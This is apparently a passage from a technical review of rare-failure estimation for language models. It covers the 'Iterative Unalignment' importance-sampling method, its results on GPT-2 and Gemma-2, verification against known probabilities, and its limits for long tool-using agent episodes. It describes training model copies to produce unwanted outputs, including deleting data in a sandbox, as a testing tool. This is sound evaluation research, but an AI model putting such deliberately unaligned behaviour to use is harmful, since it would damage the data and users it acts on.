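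After each batch of 128 outputs, the algorithm raises λ slightly if the effective sample size is below a target and lowers it if it is above. Until a tenth of the outputs contain the event, the target is 0.5% of the batch. The effective sample size is always at least 1, or 0.8% of the batch, so λ can only fall in this phase. After that, the algorithm calculates the effective sample size from only the outputs that contain the event, with a target of 10%. Yang and colleagues warn that this feedback cannot be used to verify coverage of failures that have not yet appeared.

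#### Results on 319 events

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. In 246 of the 319 events, a given token had to appear in the first 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a story. The others required three tokens together or a high score from a simple profanity classifier. The table shows how many samples GPT-2 needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain Monte Carlo meets this loose standard once the sample is large enough to contain three events on average.

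| Event | Probability | Samples, plain Monte Carlo | Samples, Iterative Unalignment | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in 10 tokens of text | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| One token, in 50 tokens of text | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
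| Three common words in a set order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times slower) |

The first two rows are averages over ten events. For events this rare, the average saving in computing time was more than 800-fold at every text length and accuracy level that Yang and colleagues plotted. Training a copy takes as much computing as writing about 46,000 ordinary outputs, so the method saves computing time only for events rarer than roughly one in 20,000. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 for comparable single-token events.

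Other methods did much worse on the same kind of event. A version of the cross-entropy method with importance weights made three test events only 1.4 to 9 times as common. A search that repeatedly rewrote the ends of existing outputs was tested on three events with probabilities below 10⁻⁵ and never produced any of them.

With 128 samples after training, about 95% of estimates for GPT-2 events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of 15 of the true probability, an error of 1.17 orders of magnitude. Plain Monte Carlo with the same computing time would almost always give an estimate of zero.

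A factor of 15 is larger than expected from the training targets. If 30% of the copy's outputs contain the event and the effective sample size of those outputs is on target at 10%, D is 9 and the relative standard error with 128 samples is about 50%. About 95% of estimates would then be within a factor of 2.6 of the true value, assuming their logarithms follow a bell curve. The actual weights are probably more uneven than in the training batches, because the copy still undersamples some of the ways the event can occur.

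### Checking estimates against known probabilities

To check these estimates, Yang and colleagues needed true probabilities, which they could not get by counting. They added up the probabilities the model gave the target token at each position of an ordinary output, stopping once the token appeared. If the model gives the token a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 positions, that output contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹ even though the token never appears. On average, this sum is exactly p. For an event with probability 4 × 10⁻⁹, about a million outputs gave a relative standard error of 0.74%.

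This is much stronger verification than in the other language-model studies. Wu and Hilton counted events in 4.3 billion random inputs, where an event with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to occur only about four times.

However, the method used for the check also makes Iterative Unalignment unnecessary for these events. At the precision reported, about 5,600 ordinary outputs would give a relative standard error of 10% without any training. Yang and colleagues chose single tokens as a stand-in for failures that have no such shortcut, because single tokens can be verified. Every event in their tests rarer than one in a million is a single-token event, and the savings were much smaller for the three-token events.

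### Long episodes with tools

Nobody has yet shown that these methods work for a large deployed agent that uses tools over a long episode. Yang and colleagues tested outputs of at most 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, on models that do not reason at length before answering. They give a formula for whole conversations but have not tested it, and using it would require a simulated user.

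Longer outputs make the weights harder to control, since an output's weight is the product of the ratios at all its tokens. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens and the logarithms of these ratios vary independently, then to keep an effective sample size of 2%, each ratio could typically differ from its usual value by only about 2%. Altering only a few decisive tokens would avoid this, as the driving tests did by altering only critical moments, but the tester would need to know which tokens are decisive.

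A copy trained to delete data would also have to run in a sandbox. The probabilities of the tools' responses cancel out of the importance weights if they are the same for the copy and the tested model. However, the estimate applies to real use only if the sandbox behaves like the real tools. Both methods need the model's parameters, which outside testers of a closed model usually do not have.

Deciding what counts as a failure is harder too. A program can check whether a token appears, but Angell and colleagues used other language models to judge whether answers were harmful. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless episode in 10,000, even a perfect estimator will give a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ for an agent that never fails.
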